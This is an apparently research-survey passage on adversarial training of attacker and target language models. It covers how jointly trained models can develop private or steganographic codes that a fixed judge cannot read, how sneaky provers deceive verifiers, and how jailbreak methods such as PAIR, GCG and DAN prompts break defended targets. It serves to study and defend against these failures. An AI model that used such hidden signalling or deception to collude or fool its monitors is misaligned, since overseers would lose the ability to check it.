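The two cells with a reward of 1 are both Nash equilibria, and nothing in the game favours either, so chance decides between them. If the sender happens to use A for the square slightly more often at first, the receiver gains by reading A as the square, which rewards the sender for using A that way. The bottom-right cell is also an equilibrium, because the sender gains nothing by sending informative messages to a receiver that ignores them.

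With two objects and two symbols, there are two equally good codes, so a sender and a receiver from different training runs have a 50% chance of sharing a code and will otherwise misunderstand every message. With ten objects and ten symbols, there are 3,628,800 equally good codes, and a sender and a receiver from different runs will agree on one object in ten on average, which is no better than guessing.

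### Codes that work without resembling language

*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) studied a larger game of this kind. The answerer model saw an object with one of four colours, one of four styles and one of four shapes. The questioner model had to find out two of these attributes, such as colour and shape, in two rounds of one symbol each. Both received the same reward. In every version, the models learned to answer all the training questions correctly, but their results on new combinations of attributes varied greatly between versions.

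| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer remembers the first round | Both attributes right on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and sent a pair of symbols that identified the whole object. Symbol 14 followed by 31 meant a red, filled triangle, and so did 40 followed by 1. This codebook had no entries for new objects. With twelve symbols, the models had enough for one per colour, style and shape, but they still didn't use them that way. The second symbol's meaning depended on the first. Each symbol had a stable meaning only in the last version, which changed both the vocabulary and the memory, so the experiment doesn't show how much each restriction contributed.

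Models that start out with English can drift away from it. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to negotiate over books, hats and balls, first by imitating 5,808 human dialogues and then by reinforcement learning. Each agent had its own hidden values for the items, so their interests partly conflicted, but both scored zero if they didn't report the same deal. When the researchers updated both agents, the language diverged from human usage. The paper mentions this in one sentence and gives no measurements, so it provides little evidence of how quickly or how far the language drifted.

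Their remedy was to freeze one agent as a model of a human partner, and to make one update on human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates. This kept the language close to normal. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts human messages better, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. But the trained agent still adapted to its frozen partner, so readable English doesn't rule out co-adaptation. It averaged 7.1 out of 10 against that partner, while an agent that had only imitated people averaged 5.4. Against real people, it scored lower than the imitation agent (4.3 compared with 4.7), mainly because fewer of its negotiations ended in a deal.

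A code can also be invisible. CycleGAN trains one network to turn aerial photographs into maps and another to turn the maps back into photographs. Training rewards the networks for making maps that look real and for recovering the original photographs. A map doesn't show details such as the colour of a roof, so the second network can't recover the photograph from the visible map alone. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) reports that the first network hid the missing details in the map as a faint, fine-grained pattern. In one case, the map showed a white roof with black dots as solid grey, but the second network restored the dots.

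The receiving network helped by becoming easier to manipulate. Chu and colleagues showed that adding a faint pattern to almost any map could make the network produce almost any photograph they chose, and that the pattern needed became fainter as training went on. A target that learned to respond to an attacker's signals might likewise become easier to control for anyone else who discovered those signals.

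*Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (2025) notes that language-model agents trained together may also develop hidden signals incidentally, in messages that look like ordinary text. None of the attacker-target experiments described so far seems to have tested for this.

### When an attacker and a target would signal

In all these games, the sender and receiver shared at least part of their reward. In a strictly zero-sum game, a signal that helps the target hurts the attacker by the same amount, so the attacker does better without it.

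Suppose the target handles 70 per cent of prompts correctly, by refusing the harmful ones and answering the rest. If the attacker put a certain word at the start of every harmful prompt, the target could learn to handle all of them correctly. When each correct response earns the target 1 and costs the attacker 1, the signal costs the attacker 0.3 per prompt on average. Now add a bonus s that both models receive for every correct response. The signal changes the attacker's average reward by

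0.3 × (s − 1),

so signalling pays once s is greater than 1. Some shared reward is necessary for a code, but a small amount may not be enough.

The designs described earlier give the models little reason to signal to each other. Self-RedTeam's format bonus depends only on each model's own output. Its faithfulness bonus can make blunt requests worthwhile for the attacker, but the target can recognise those without a code. In AdvGame, both players benefit from readable text, which doesn't require a code either. The risk is greater when a designer rewards both models for the same outcome, such as a conversation that ends with a helpful and harmless answer.

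A zero-sum reward doesn't stop the target from learning to recognise the attacker's unintended habits, such as the thriller plots in AdvGRPO's attacks. Self-RedTeam reduces this risk by having the attacker rewrite harmless seeds as well as harmful ones, so that the attacker's style alone doesn't reveal whether a prompt is harmful.

### Two models against a third

In *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, Abadi and Andersen (2016) trained networks to communicate in a private code. A network called Alice encrypted a random 16-bit message with a 16-bit key. Bob, who had the key, had to recover the message, while Eve tried to do the same without the key. Alice and Bob shared a loss that was low when Bob made few errors and Eve got about half the bits wrong. The target for Eve was half because, if she got every bit wrong, she could recover the message by flipping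 every bit of her answer.

There are many equally good solutions here too. Alice could encrypt a message by flipping the bits where the key has a 1, and any reordering of the key's bits would work equally well if Bob used the same order. That gives about 21 trillion codes. The networks found other schemes, in which changing one bit of the key altered several parts of the encrypted message.

In 14 of 20 runs, Bob recovered the messages almost perfectly and Eve got more than 7.3 bits wrong, close to the 8 expected from guessing. Abadi and Andersen then froze Alice and Bob and trained a new Eve from scratch five times for each pair. The best new Eve for each pair got between 4.67 and 6.97 bits wrong, so all 14 codes were weaker than they had appeared during training. Alice and Bob had partly adapted to the particular Eve they trained against.

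Eve could counter the early codes because she was learning too. A judge with fixed weights can't adapt, so an attacker and a target that shared a reward might develop a code it couldn't read, even if they had no secret key.

### Keeping the language ordinary

A KL penalty discourages a private code by penalizing unusual text, but the penalty for a short signal can be very small. Suppose an attacker's reference model starts half of its prompts with "Please", whatever the seed. The attacker could begin to use "Please" for every harmful seed and never for a harmless one. The probability of the opening it chooses would rise from 1/2 to 1, which adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the KL divergence. With AdvGame's β of 0.1, the penalty is only 0.07. A hundred independent signals of this kind would raise it to about 7, so the KL penalty is much better at preventing a new language than a single code word.

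A weak KL penalty may not prevent even a new language. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to solve school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers and applying a small KL penalty. Late in training, its written solutions became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. No second model took part in this training, so strange text is not by itself evidence of a code between two models, since rewards that ignore readability can also produce it.

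Continued training on human text directly encourages the models to keep using words in their normal sense. Lewis and colleagues combined it with a frozen partner, so their results don't show how well it works alone. Wei and colleagues point out that many languages are sufficient for any particular game, and that some are more efficient than English because they can specialise. Human examples counteract the pressure towards such languages only to the extent that they resemble the situations in which the models talk to each other.

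Another safeguard is to disturb the messages. In CycleGAN, random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 ruined most of the reconstruction, as did saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail. But Chu and colleagues made these changes after training, and networks trained with noise might learn a code that survives it. For text, a third model could paraphrase the attacker's message before the target reads it. This would remove many signals based on wording but also spoil real attacks that depend on exact wording, such as encoded requests, so it makes sense to paraphrase only some of the messages in each batch. Comparing the target's responses to the original and paraphrased versions could also reveal a signal.

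Kottur and colleagues' results suggest limiting the communication channel between models, but their restrictions made the private code more regular without removing it. A language model also needs a vocabulary of more than four symbols.

Whether changing partners prevents private codes depends on where the partners come from. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained a population of agents for a cooperative card game, and the agents still played badly with partners from other runs. A population that trains together can settle on one shared code. Partners from separate runs are more useful because they have had no chance to develop a shared code.

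### Training for conventions that survive relabelling

Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, prevents some arbitrary codes from forming. They explain it with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and are paid only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Two agents trained together settle on one of the nine because it pays more. But agents trained separately usually settle on different levers, so when paired they earn only 1/9, or 0.11, on average. Strangers do better to choose the 0.9 lever, which both can identify without agreeing beforehand.

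Ordinary self-play looks for the policy that does best with its own partner. Other-play randomly relabels everything that is interchangeable in the game, separately for each player, and looks for

max over π of the average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where J is the shared reward, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies and φ is a relabelling. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers, so a plan to meet at any one of them usually fails. In the referential game, it swaps A and B half of the time, so no code scores better than guessing. For a designer who wants to stop two models signalling, that is the desired result.

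Hu and colleagues tested the method on Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and have to give hints. The five colours are interchangeable, so they can be relabelled in 120 ways. The researchers trained 12 agents with each method and measured average scores out of 25. Some agents also had an auxiliary task of predicting which of their cards were playable.

| Training | With own partner | With partners from other runs |
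|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play with auxiliary task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores with an agent's own partner are almost identical, so they don't reveal the problem. In one mismatched pair of self-play agents, one agent hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", and the other took it to mean "play your second card". The auxiliary task helped at least as much as other-play did, probably because it tied the agents' play to facts about the cards.

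Other-play also helped with human partners. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an other-play agent and one with an earlier self-play agent, averaging 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. The test was small, but the other-play agent won 15 of the 20 same-deck comparisons, tied two and lost three.

Relabelling removes only the codes that depend on the labels. One of Hu's other-play agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and this convention survives any shuffling of the colours. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) proved that several incompatible conventions can be equally good under other-play, and that the method doesn't reliably choose the same one each time. They added a tie-breaking rule, but pointed out that arbitrary tie-breaking is what this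 kind of training was meant to avoid.

Most English words are not interchangeable, so a designer can't apply other-play to whole messages. But the designer can shuffle the arbitrary parts of a task, such as file names, identification numbers and the order of options, and give the attacker and target different versions. Neither model can then use those details as a code.

### Prover-verifier games

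Sometimes one model needs to send another useful information, and shuffling or paraphrasing the messages would interfere. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trains a weak model, the verifier, to answer yes-or-no questions with the help of a stronger model, the prover. The verifier is rewarded for correct answers, while the prover is rewarded whenever the verifier answers yes. Their rewards align when the correct answer is yes and conflict when it is no, so the verifier has to learn which messages it can check for itself.

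The protocol should be complete, meaning that some prover can always convince the verifier when the right answer is yes, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it when the right answer is no. Whether we can expect training to produce such a protocol depends on which player chooses a strategy first and when the question appears. Anil and colleagues analyse all eight possible orders.

| Order | Result at equilibrium |
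|---|---|
| Verifier chooses first, question appears later | Always complete and sound |
| Both choose at once, then the question appears | Can be complete and sound, but the verifier may also ignore the prover |
| Prover chooses first, then the verifier, then the question appears | The prover's messages contain no useful information |
| Question appears before the verifier chooses | The verifier simply gives the known answer |

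A prover that chooses first keeps its messages uninformative because informative ones would raise its average loss. Its loss is −log q, where q is the probability that the verifier gives to yes. In this example, yes is the right answer to half the questions. If the messages reveal nothing, the best verifier always sets q to 0.5, and the prover's loss is 0.69. If the messages let the verifier set q to 0.9 when the answer is yes and 0.1 when it is no, the prover's average loss is (0.11 + 2.30) / 2 = 1.20, because its loss rises more when the answer is no than it falls when the answer is yes.

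When the verifier chooses first, it has to allow for the best deception any prover could attempt, so it does best by accepting only claims it can check. The prover's best reply is then to supply a valid proof whenever one exists. The corresponding rule for an attacker and a target is to choose the target by how well it resists an attacker that has already adapted to it. If the target always moves last, it only has to resist the attacker it has just faced.

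Training a model against every possible reply is impractical, so Anil and colleagues updated the two models in turns, then tested the verifier by freezing it and optimising a prover against it. In one task, the verifier had to say whether an image contained a blue cross but could look at only part of the image, so the prover sent it coordinates. They compared this adversarial game with collaborative training, in which the prover was rewarded for leading the verifier to the right answer. In the frozen-verifier test, the verifier from the adversarial game still rejected every false claim, while the one from collaborative training rejected none. (The paper's tables label these figures precision, but the captions call them specificity, which fits, because a verifier that accepts every true claim can't have a precision of zero.) The collaborative pair had learned to communicate, but its verifier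 had no defence against a prover that didn't follow their convention.

### The effect on human checking

Kirchner and colleagues extended the game to written solutions of school mathematics problems. A single prover earned reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its sneaky role. The verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. At the start of each round, the researchers reset both models and trained the verifier on solutions from all the earlier provers, so the sneaky prover had to find a new kind of error.

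In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), 75 people had 45 seconds to judge whether each model-written solution was correct, and made 15,983 judgements in total. They made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correct answers as on less optimised solutions. After the prover-verifier game, people could check the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, and the prover kept about half of the accuracy gain from training only for correct answers.

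This is good evidence that text written for a weak model to check can also be easier for people to check. The size of the effect probably depends on the time limit, because the model trained only for correct answers also wrote longer solutions, often solving a problem in several ways. Kirchner and colleagues used a single set of fairly easy problems with known answers. They report that people found sneaky solutions from later rounds harder to judge, but the ten people in this pilot saw the rounds in order, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

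When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the solutions filled up with repeated phrases. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. If so, that is another reason not to build an attacker and its judge from the same model.

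The verifier could also learn to recognise the prover's role instead of checking its reasoning. In the first round, a very small classifier could tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones almost perfectly by their style, but by the last round it could do little better than guess. A different reward gave a fixed penalty to any solution that didn't suit the prover's role, however convincing the solution was. With that reward, the two styles stayed easy to separate and the verifier didn't steadily become more robust. Anyone training an attacker can similarly check whether a small classifier can tell attacks from harmless prompts by style alone.

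The lost accuracy may be avoidable. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, train a solver for correctness, freeze it, and then train a second model to translate its solutions into a form that a verifier can check. They leave tests with human readers to future work.

A designer can also use a verifier that doesn't learn. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes Self-Proving Models, a 2024 method in which a hand-written program questions the model about each answer before accepting it. No model, however it was trained, should be able to make the program accept a wrong answer. Such a program can't develop a private code with the model, but nobody knows how to write one that tests exactly for harmful advice.

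## Testing the target with attackers it was not trained with

Since no program can test exactly for harmful advice, a designer has to look for a target's weaknesses by attacking it. The attack success rate from training is a poor measure of those weaknesses because it depends on the attacker used. If only 10 per cent of attacks succeed at the end of training, the target may be strong, or the attacker may be weak, as Bullwinkel and colleagues found when both models started untrained. The target may also have learned to resist little beyond that attacker's usual attacks.

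A designer can check whether an attacker is weak by testing it on a model without special defences. Paulus and colleagues did this with AdvGame's Qwen attacker, giving it ten attempts at each harmful request in HarmBench's test set. It succeeded at least once on 55.6 per cent of requests against the original Qwen2.5, but on only 11.3 per cent against AdvGame's target. The attacker was capable, so the low rate reflects some strength in the target.

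A target that resists the attacker it was trained with may not resist others. To test this, a designer can pair the target with attackers from other training runs, try unrelated attack methods, or freeze the target and train a new attacker against it. These tests are listed from least to most resource-intensive.

### Swapping partners between runs

Researchers often repeat a training run with different random seeds, which leaves them with several attackers and several targets. Playing every attacker against every target is a form of cross-play that needs no further training.

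Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) reduced cross-play to a single number in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, which also introduced PSRO. They trained pairs of agents that differed only in their random seed, then put the average score of every combination in a square table. The diagonal cells hold the pairs that trained together. If D is the mean of the diagonal and O is the mean of the other cells, the proportional loss is

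(D − O) / D.

A loss of zero means that agents do as well with partners they did not train with as with their training partners. Lanctot and colleagues call the dependence on a particular partner joint-policy correlation. They measured it in simple grid worlds where each agent sees only its surroundings. In laser tag, an agent scores by hitting the other twice with a beam. The scores below are the two agents' combined rewards. The last column gives the loss after training with a parallel version of PSRO, which trains agents against mixtures of policies.

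| Game | D | O | Loss | Loss with mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, medium map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% | 8.2% |
| Laser tag, large map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 15.0% |
| Gathering apples | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Reaching a destination | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | Below zero |

(The printed means for the medium map give 60.7 per cent, not 62.5.) The loss grew with the size of the map, because agents on larger maps see less of the action. It almost disappeared in the last two games, presumably because they need little coordination. Training against mixtures removed most of the loss in laser tag and had little effect on the scores of training partners, which fell slightly on two maps and rose on the third.

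The formula needs adjusting for attack success rates, where lower is better for the target. The table below gives an invented example with three training runs.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker 1** | 10% | 32% | 46% |
| **Attacker 2** | 28% | 12% | 44% |
| **Attacker 3** | 5% | 7% | 8% |

The mean success rate is 10 per cent on the diagonal and 27 per cent elsewhere. Putting these figures into the formula gives −1.7, and if the diagonal mean were close to zero, small changes in it would greatly change the result. The share of attacks that the target resists is a better measure to use. D is then 90 and O is 73, so the loss is (90 − 73) / 90, or 19 per cent.

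The individual cells are more useful than the average. Target 3 is the weakest of the three targets, because the other two attackers beat it almost half the time. It appears the most robust when tested only with its own attacker, which has a success rate of 8 per cent, but attacker 3 hardly beats any target. Attacker 3 also lowers the average for attackers that a target was not trained with, which is a reason to report each target's worst result as well.

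Each of Bullwinkel's ablation results comes from three runs, which would be enough for a table like this. La Malfa's team's contests between shared-weight models and adapters were a smaller version of the same test.

AdvGame reports how the attacker from its main version performed against several targets. The attacker succeeded on 11.3 per cent of requests against the target it was trained with, and on 8.8 per cent against the target from AdvGame-IPO, a version with a different preference loss. It succeeded on 23.8 per cent against the AdvGame-GRPO target and 40.9 per cent against Self-RedTeam's. The IPO target resisted the attacker about as well as the main target did, despite not being trained with it. This counts against the idea that the main target's low rate comes from the two models adapting specifically to each other. A full test would also need the main target's results against the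 IPO and GRPO attackers.

### Pricing algorithms that stopped colluding

Economists have found the same effect in a setting where collusion is easy to measure. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated two competing firms whose prices are set by learning algorithms. In each period, an algorithm sees both firms' last prices, picks one of 20 prices and earns the resulting profit. The collusion index is

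(average profit − competitive profit) / (greatest joint profit − competitive profit),

where the competitive profit is the one at the Nash equilibrium of a single period. An index of 0 means ordinary competition, and 1 means that the firms earn as much as they could by fixing prices together.

Algorithms that trained together reached an index between 0.70 and 0.87, which they sustained by punishing price cuts. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other lowered its prices too, and both then gradually returned to the old level.

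Next, the researchers paired algorithms from separate runs and stopped them learning. Collusion vanished, and average profits stayed at about the competitive level. Two runs could settle on the same high prices but learn different punishments, so a strategy that led one partner back to high prices led another to different prices. In a further test, the new rival also had different costs from the old one, and the researchers found a loss of 72 per cent when they applied Lanctot's formula to the collusion index.

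Other experiments by Eschenbaum and colleagues show how a partner swap can mislead. When the algorithms kept learning after the swap, they eventually restored a fairly high level of collusion, so a designer should freeze both models during the test. When each algorithm could see only its own last price, it could no longer learn strategies that depended on one rival's habits. Collusion then arose in fewer market conditions, but where it did arise, it survived the change of partner.

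Simple collusion can therefore pass a cross-play test. An attacker that holds back by sending blunt requests will fail against nearly every target from any run. If all the runs produce attackers like this, the targets will look robust in every cell of the table. Only an attacker that this training method didn't produce would reveal the problem.

### Trying unrelated attack methods

Several automated attacks are available off the shelf. In PAIR, a language model writes an attack, reads the target's response and revises the attack. TAP works similarly but explores several lines of revision and drops the unpromising ones. Both produce readable text. GCG instead adds a string of tokens to the request and uses the target's gradients to choose token replacements that make a harmful answer more likely. The resulting string usually looks like gibberish.

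Paulus and colleagues ran all three against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models.

| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGame's attacker, ten attempts | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% |
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |

AdvGame's target resisted PAIR and TAP at least as well as it resisted its own attacker, which is good evidence that it learned something general about readable attacks. However, GCG succeeded against it more than twice as often as the training attacker did. Self-RedTeam's target resisted GCG slightly better than AdvGame's did, although PAIR and TAP broke it four to five times as often as they broke AdvGame's.

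Paulus and colleagues limited their aim to natural-language attacks, and they note that a filter for improbable text can catch the others. This limit is reasonable if the finished product includes such a filter, but someone who downloads the target's weights and runs it alone doesn't have that protection. A low GCG success rate would also need careful interpretation, because gradient masking can make the attack fail even when the target isn't robust.

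The DAN role-play prompts, an old list written by humans, succeeded more often against AdvGame's Llama 3.1 target than any of the automated attacks did. The target's own attacker succeeded on 9.7 per cent of requests, PAIR on 9.1, TAP on 12.8 and GCG on 24.4. The DAN prompts succeeded on 42.0 per cent, not far below the 49.3 per cent for the original model. Three other defences, applied to the closely related Llama 3, kept the DAN rate at 1 per cent or less, so these prompts are not especially hard to resist. All three refused more harmless requests than AdvGame's target did, though LAT complied with 68.0 per cent of harmless WildJailbreak prompts, nearly as many as AdvGame's target. Fixed collections of prompts take little compute to run, and these results are a reason to include them even when adaptive attacks are available.

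When Liu and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on Self-RedTeam, how much the model had improved depended heavily on the attack method. Each cell shows the attack success rate before and after training.

| Attack | 3 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 29.7% → 14.8% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 21.8% → 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 51.8% → 45.2% | 55.5% → 33.6% | 17.0% → 10.5% |
| X-Teaming | 88% → 62% | 88% → 80% | 76% → 66% |

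X-Teaming's multi-message attacks still succeeded against the 7-billion-parameter target 80 per cent of the time. Self-RedTeam's training game consists of one message and one reply, so it gave the target no training in resisting requests that build up over a conversation. The PAIR results alone would make the target seem much safer than it is.

The same attack method can have different success rates when different teams run it. Liu and colleagues measured a PAIR success rate of 18.5 per cent on their 7-billion-parameter target, while Paulus and colleagues measured 37.2 per cent using the weights Liu's team had published. The teams also got different rates for the original model, 30.5 and 45.0 per cent respectively, so the difference probably comes from how they ran the attack. Training cut PAIR's successes by 39 per cent in Liu's test and 17 per cent in Paulus's, so it is safest to compare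 success rates within a single team's test.

Attackers from other projects can also test a target. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker to write up to five messages against GPT-4.1, and it succeeded on 91.0 per cent of HarmBench requests. It still succeeded on 82.0 to 88.5 per cent against three smaller models that it had never trained with. An attacker that transfers this well can test a new target with little extra work.

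### Training a new attacker against a frozen target

PAIR and X-Teaming adapt to a target's responses during an attack, but they don't get better at attacking that target from one request to the next. A new attacker trained against the frozen target does get better, as the new Eves did against Abadi and Andersen's codes. Its success rate is an estimate of how exploitable the target is.

Let S(A, T) be the success rate of attacker A against target T. For any attacker A′ that training finds,

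S(A′, T) ≤ max over A of S(A, T).

The new attacker's success rate is therefore a lower bound on the worst case. In very small games, researchers can calculate the worst case exactly, as Lanctot and colleagues did for a version of poker with a six-card deck. Nobody can do this for a language model, because there are too many possible attackers to check.

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) showed that a new attacker can find weaknesses in a trained target with comparatively little training. They attacked simulated robots that Trapit Bansal's team had trained against saved versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps. The new attackers trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3 per cent as long, and could observe a target's actions but not its weights.

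In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. Gleave's blocker fell to the ground and stayed there in a contorted position, yet the runner usually failed to get past it. To find out why, the researchers tested a second version of the runner that could not see where the blocker was.

| Blocker | Wins against normal runner | Wins against runner that can't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
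| Newly trained attacker | 86% | About 1% |

Blinding the runner made it perform worse against a normal blocker but removed almost all of its weakness to the new attacker. The attacker was on the ground and could hardly block the runner physically, so the attack worked through what the runner saw. Unusual behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner, as blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1 per cent of the time.

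These robots could beat a range of ordinary opponents, so Gleave and colleagues argue that they were not simply fitted to their training partners. Testing them with swapped partners would probably have missed the weakness. The new attackers did not always succeed. In a sumo game, where falling over means losing, the attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. This worked well against one target, but against two others it won less often than the best ordinary opponent.

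Training the runner further against the new attacker protected it from that attacker. But when Gleave and colleagues repeated the search, they found another attacker that beat the retrained runner, this time by physically blocking it.

### Superhuman Go programs

Weaknesses like those in Bansal's robots can also occur in highly capable systems. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang and colleagues tested KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go. Their attacker won 97 per cent of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, even though human amateurs could beat the attacker. The attacker led KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, which KataGo misjudged as safe until it was too late to save them. Go players had used KataGo as a partner and analyst since 2019, but as far as Wang's team knew, none had exploited this weakness.

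People can learn the attack, and they can also teach a beginner to defend against it, so it looked like a weakness that training could fix. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each one:

- KataGo's developer had added hand-made examples of the ring attack to the program's practice games.
- Tseng's team trained a target and an attacker in turns for nine rounds.
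- They also built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's own design caused the weakness.

The table shows how often new attackers beat the defended programs. Visits measure how much a program searches before each move, and 64 visits are enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level.

| Defended program | Visits | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
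| Hand-made examples, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made examples, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made examples, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

In the attack behind the 91 per cent result, the attacker arranged a position in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and then could not take one back, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. Finding this attack took 6 per cent as much compute as training KataGo. All the other attacks in the table were variations on the ring.

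The nine-round experiment is the most relevant to joint training. In each round, the target played 18 per cent of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. A new version of the attacker then trained against the improved target. The target's training data still included games from earlier rounds, so it retained what it had learned from them. By the end, it could beat the attackers from all eight previous rounds. Yet an attacker that had not trained against the intermediate targets learned to win 81 per cent of games against the final target at 512 visits, using less than 5 per cent of that target's training compute.

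The experiment also produced misleading success rates during training. In rounds five, six and eight, the attacker did poorly against its own target, which a designer could have mistaken for a better defence. But the final attacker beat the targets from every round. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the attackers in those three rounds had got stuck, and that the targets were no more robust than the others.

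The defences did help. KataGo's patched version never lost to the original attacker, and new attackers won less often against the defended versions than the original had against an undefended one, at least when the target searched deeply. Defending against a known attack also took relatively little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the targets. Tseng and colleagues therefore recommend finding faster ways to generate attacks, so that a target can train against many more of them. They also suggest PSRO and defences that update the target during an attack.

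KataGo's developer responded to some of the new attacks in February 2024 by adding positions from them to the practice games. Tseng's team then trained the attacker that won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 version. They did not test any later version, so we can't tell from their figures how well later versions would resist attack.

A target should be easier to defend in Go than in language, since an attacker has only a few hundred legal moves and both sides agree on who won. But Go is harder in one respect, because a Go program has to keep playing, while a language model can refuse a suspicious request. The Go results are strong evidence that beating all past attackers does not make a target robust, but they don't show how often a new attacker would beat a language-model target. None of the AdvGame and Self-RedTeam tests above involved training a new attacker against the finished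 target.

### When the search finds nothing

A successful attack proves that the target has a weakness, but a failed search shows only that one search method did not find a weakness with the compute and access it had. Suppose an attacker makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. Its true success rate is probably below 1 per cent, because a rate of 1 per cent would produce 300 failures in a row only about 5 per cent of the time. This estimate applies only to the kinds of attack that this attacker tends to write, and more attempts would make it more precise without extending it to other attackers.

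The nine-round Go target shows how large the difference can be. The final attacker from the nine rounds won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. The new attacker that did so well at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096, and it had stopped improving after 1,401 GPU-days of training. Another attacker, trained from a different starting point, also stalled and failed when the target searched deeply. From those two attackers alone, a tester could reasonably have concluded that deep search made the target nearly safe.

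A failed search is better evidence that the target is robust when the search is strong. A search that also fails against an undefended model is probably weak. A stricter control is to train a copy of the target to fail on one rare kind of request and check whether the search finds that failure. Repeating the search from different starting points also helps. Gleave and colleagues trained five attackers against each target and kept the best, and Tseng and colleagues found the two-stone trick by starting from an early, less specialised version of the original attacker.

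Plotting success against the compute spent on the attack is also useful. If success is still rising when the budget runs out, the result mostly reflects the size of the budget. If it has been flat for a long time in several independent runs, an outsider using the same method would probably do no better, though a different method might. The test attacker should have at least as much access as real attackers will. That means many queries and full responses for a target behind a company's interface, and the weights as well for a target whose weights will be public.
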